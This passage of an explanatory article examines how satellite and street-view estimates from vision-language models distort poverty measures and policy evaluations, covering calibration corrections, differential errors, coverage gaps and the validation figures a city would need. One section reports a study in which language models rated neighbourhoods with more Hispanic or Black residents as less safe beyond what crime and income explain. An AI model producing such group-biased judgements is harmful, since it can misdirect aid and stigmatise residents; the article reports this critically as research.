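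Converting the estimates with the calibration line multiplies the raw difference by 2.2, which gives 3 points, still less than 5. This happens because the line produces the best guess for each area, and best guesses vary less than the true values. To estimate the effect of a policy, an analyst has to divide the raw difference by 0.27 instead.

### Correcting compression without new survey data

Prediction-powered inference removes this bias if the city has a fresh random sample of true values. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud try to remove it without collecting a new sample. They want one team to produce a wealth map that many other teams can use to evaluate different programmes, an idea they call "one map, many trials".

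Their simpler method, linear calibration correction, uses survey data that the first team held back when training the model. The team fits the line

prediction = k × true value + m

and then reverses it:

corrected value = (prediction − m) / k.

Dividing by k restores the size of differences between groups, but it also increases the noise. In the example with an R² of 0.6, k is also 0.6, and the correction raises the typical error for a single area from 6.3 points to 8.2. A city would therefore need two maps, a corrected one for comparing groups and an uncorrected one for estimating the poverty rate of a particular area.

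The second method applies Tweedie's formula, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and has the same variance in all areas, but unlike the linear method, it doesn't assume a straight-line relationship.

Pettersson and colleagues tested both in a simulation with 51 known treatment effects. A slope of 1 means that the estimated effects are the right size on average:

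| Method | Slope | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Ratledge and colleagues' training penalty | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% new data | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration correction | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The Tweedie result is a little hard to interpret because the experiments tested a different version of the method from the one the paper proves unbiased. In the version in the proof, the adjustments average to zero within each group, so the whole correction to a policy effect comes from dividing by k, as in the linear method. The experiments set k to 1 and took the adjustments from the training data.

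The gains on real data were smaller. Pettersson and colleagues compared African villages near Chinese and World Bank aid projects with other villages, once using surveyed wealth and once using wealth predicted from satellite images. On a 100-point wealth scale, the two results differed by an average of 0.69 points without correction and 0.57 with Tweedie's correction. The correction brought 20 of the 29 comparisons closer to the survey result and moved nine further away. Compression was mild before correction, perhaps because the villages differed a lot before any project started, and large differences between regions are easy to see in satellite images.

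Both corrections assume that predictions relate to true values in the same way in the new study as in the calibration data, and that the remaining errors are unrelated to the policy. Pettersson and colleagues warn that corrected predictions can still be biased in other ways.

Neither method seems to have a published test on VLM estimates, but the linear method can be checked roughly against the Phoenix averages. GPT-4o put poverty 16 points higher in redlined areas than in the affluent comparison group. Dividing by the estimated k of 0.27 gives a gap of 59 points, which is 11 points too large, since the benchmark gap is 48. Sampling error in the ACS explains part of the excess, because noise in the benchmark lowers the estimate of k. If the survey error were 7 points, k would be about 0.30 and the corrected gap 53 points. The remaining 5-point excess suggests that GPT-4o's errors differ between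 redlined and affluent areas, a problem neither correction can fix.

### Errors that depend on the policy

Statisticians call an error differential if it varies with the treatment or group under study. It adds a second term to the measured effect:

measured effect = k × true effect + (average error in affected areas − average error elsewhere),

where the errors are whatever remains after allowing for compression.

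A policy can cause unequal errors by changing how a street looks without changing what the analyst wants to measure. Suppose a city pays for new paint and windows in some neighbourhoods, and residents' incomes stay the same. If the VLM treats boarded windows as a sign of poverty, its poverty estimates might fall by 3 points in those neighbourhoods. An analyst using those estimates would wrongly conclude that the programme had reduced poverty. The prompt given to GPT-4o in Phoenix listed potholes and window bars as signs of neglect, so the model's estimates would be a bad outcome measure for a road-repair scheme.

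Ratledge and colleagues took precautions against this in Uganda. They left household electricity out of the wealth index and used only daytime images with 30-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show power lines. Night-time images would have shown directly which villages had electricity. Researchers using street photographs can't easily hide the treatment this way, but they can leave the affected features out of the prompt.

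Rambachan and colleagues assume that, among places with the same true outcome and treatment status, images in the study look like those in the data that link images to outcomes. Their method then doesn't require measured outcomes in the places under study. If the linking data come entirely from places without the policy, the assumption has to be stronger, because those data can't show whether the policy changes the image directly. A city needs this stronger assumption if it calibrates a VLM on ordinary streets and then uses it to evaluate a façade grant.

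Errors can also differ between neighbourhoods because of what a model has learned about an area's history or reputation. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, how safe it is to walk at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. They gave each model the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates, or both, but no photographs.

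In Los Angeles, showing the models names lowered the ratings more where a larger share of residents were Hispanic. All seven models also gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents after Nguyen and Lin adjusted for violent crime and income. The same pattern appeared in Chicago for the share of Black residents, but that share correlates with violent crime at 0.75, so the data can't separate a response to race from a response to crime. Hiding the names removed the bias, but for most models it also removed nearly all the useful information about crime.

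The effect was larger in models that were better at telling a city's neighbourhoods apart. If the same holds for VLMs that recognise a place from a photograph, better models could have a larger bias of this kind. This bias would probably inflate the measured effect of redlining, since many redlined areas still have large minority populations. No one has yet run the test with photographs, so this is only a possibility.

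### Accuracy across countries and within them

In a small audit of its regression-based GDP estimates, *CityLens* reports an R² of 0.40 for cities in the Global North and 0.17 for cities in the Global South. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of geographic bias, but not every city fits the pattern. With features from Gemma3-12B, São Paulo and Shanghai were among the best-predicted cities, while Mumbai and Moscow had an R² near or below zero. Street photographs may contain less information about economic activity where rich and poor live close together.

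Beneduce and colleagues found an even larger gap, but much of it could come from how they measured accuracy. Their F1 score combines the share of "safe" answers that are right with the share of safe scenes that the VLM identifies. A VLM that classified every scene as safe would score 0.89 in a city where 80% of scenes are labelled safe, and 0.46 where 30% are. LLaVA classified 94% of scenes as safe and scored 0.71 in the Global North and 0.42 in the Global South, where fewer scenes are labelled safe. They caution against attributing the gap solely to VLMs being less able to judge poorer cities. They also note that most of the people whose ratings produced the labels lived in the Global North, so part of the gap may reflect how outsiders see streets in the Global South.

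Earlier vision-language models also performed unevenly across income groups on photographs of single households. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) drew attention to this using Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labelled with each family's income.

Wealth estimates can have high accuracy for a whole country but low accuracy for the people a programme is meant to help. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, predicted wealth from satellite images in ten countries. The rank correlation with survey data was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas. Much of the national accuracy seemed to come from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones.

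They then simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of regions. Where wealth and urbanisation were closely linked, rural areas tended to receive too little aid because compression made them look richer than they were. Relying on urbanisation as a sign of wealth could also cause the programme to miss some of the urban poor. Adjusting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas helped in some countries but required reliable data on which areas were urban.

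Compression that is the same everywhere doesn't change the order of neighbourhoods, so it matters mainly for grants with a fixed cut-off. With an average poverty rate of 20% and a slope of 0.6, a neighbourhood with 45% poverty gets an estimate of 35% and misses out on a grant that starts at 40%. Errors that differ between groups can also put neighbourhoods in the wrong order.

### Missing and outdated photographs

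A VLM can't estimate conditions on a street that nobody photographed, and the gaps in coverage are systematic. *Coverage and bias of street view imagery in mapping the urban environment* (Fan, Feng and Biljecki, 2024) cites earlier work that found sparse coverage in poorer parts of Latin America and Africa. Within cities, cameras more often reach busy, dense or wealthy streets, and they miss informal settlements without roads that cars can use.

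Even good road coverage can leave many buildings out of view. Fan and colleagues calculated which buildings are visible from Street View positions every 50 metres in central London. Images covered most of the road length in nearly every part of the study area, but only 62.4% of buildings were in view. On average, the images showed 12.4% of a building's façade. The visible homes housed about 66% of residents, so an estimate for an area effectively leaves out the homes of the other third. Coverage was worst deep inside residential neighbourhoods. Shops, offices and industrial buildings made up a larger share of what the images showed than of all buildings, and homes made up a smaller share.

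Gaps in image coverage can greatly change which places are analysed. Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align*, compared image-based scores with places that Helsinki residents had marked as attractive or unattractive for walking. They could use only places with at least five images within 50 metres. That left 685 of the 835 unattractive places but only 517 of at least 1,193 attractive ones, largely because many green spaces have no road access. Unattractive places made up at most 41% of all marked places, but 57% of those the study could use.

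Old photographs cause a different error, since the estimate describes the street as it was when photographed. In *Street View for Whom?*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared the age of the newest Google image with neighbourhood characteristics in Atlanta, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. In Seattle and Chicago, the images were older where incomes and home values were higher. In Seattle, image age correlated with home value at 0.34, with income at 0.28 and with the share of non-white residents at −0.28. In Detroit, most of these correlations were close to zero.

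These correlations are modest, and income no longer predicted image age once Wang and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics. Density and walking may explain image age better than income does, since images were newer where more people walk to work. An earlier study of five American cities, cited by Wang and colleagues, found the longest delays in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and some Latin American results also show this opposite pattern. Because the pattern varies between places, a city has to check its own images.

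Howell and colleagues avoided differences in image age by using only photographs from 2023. This excludes any area not photographed that year, so a city that did the same would have no estimates for those areas instead of outdated ones.

### Error breakdowns to publish before estimates guide spending

Liu and colleagues say that nobody should use model outputs tested on *CityLens* for policy without an ethical review, a fairness assessment and validation for the specific purpose. For a poverty estimate that will direct money, a validation study should publish at least these figures:

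- **Average error with its sign, by group.** Useful groups include income level, racial composition, age of housing and, for a policy evaluation, affected and unaffected areas.
- **The slope of the estimates on the benchmark, overall and within each group.** A lower slope in one group means that the estimates hide more of the differences there.
- **Rank correlation within groups.** A citywide figure may mostly reflect the contrast between the centre and the suburbs.
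- **Missing areas and image dates, by group.** This should include the share of residents whose homes no photograph shows.
- **Mistakes under the actual spending rule.** The study should count how many qualifying areas would lose money and how many others would gain it, again by group.

Each figure needs an uncertainty interval, which will be wide for small groups. Measuring the average error in Phoenix's redlined areas to within 3 points would require at least 84 such areas, but there are only 27.

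Grouping areas by the same survey figures that serve as the benchmark makes even accurate image estimates look compressed toward the average. Areas with very high measured poverty include some where the survey happened to interview too many poor households. If true poverty rates have an SD of 10 points and the survey error has an SD of 6, areas measured at 20 points above the mean are, on average, only about 15 points above it. A perfect image estimate would then appear about 5 points too low in the poorest areas and 5 points too high in the richest. Researchers can avoid this by forming the groups from a separate source, such as tax records or an earlier survey of different households.
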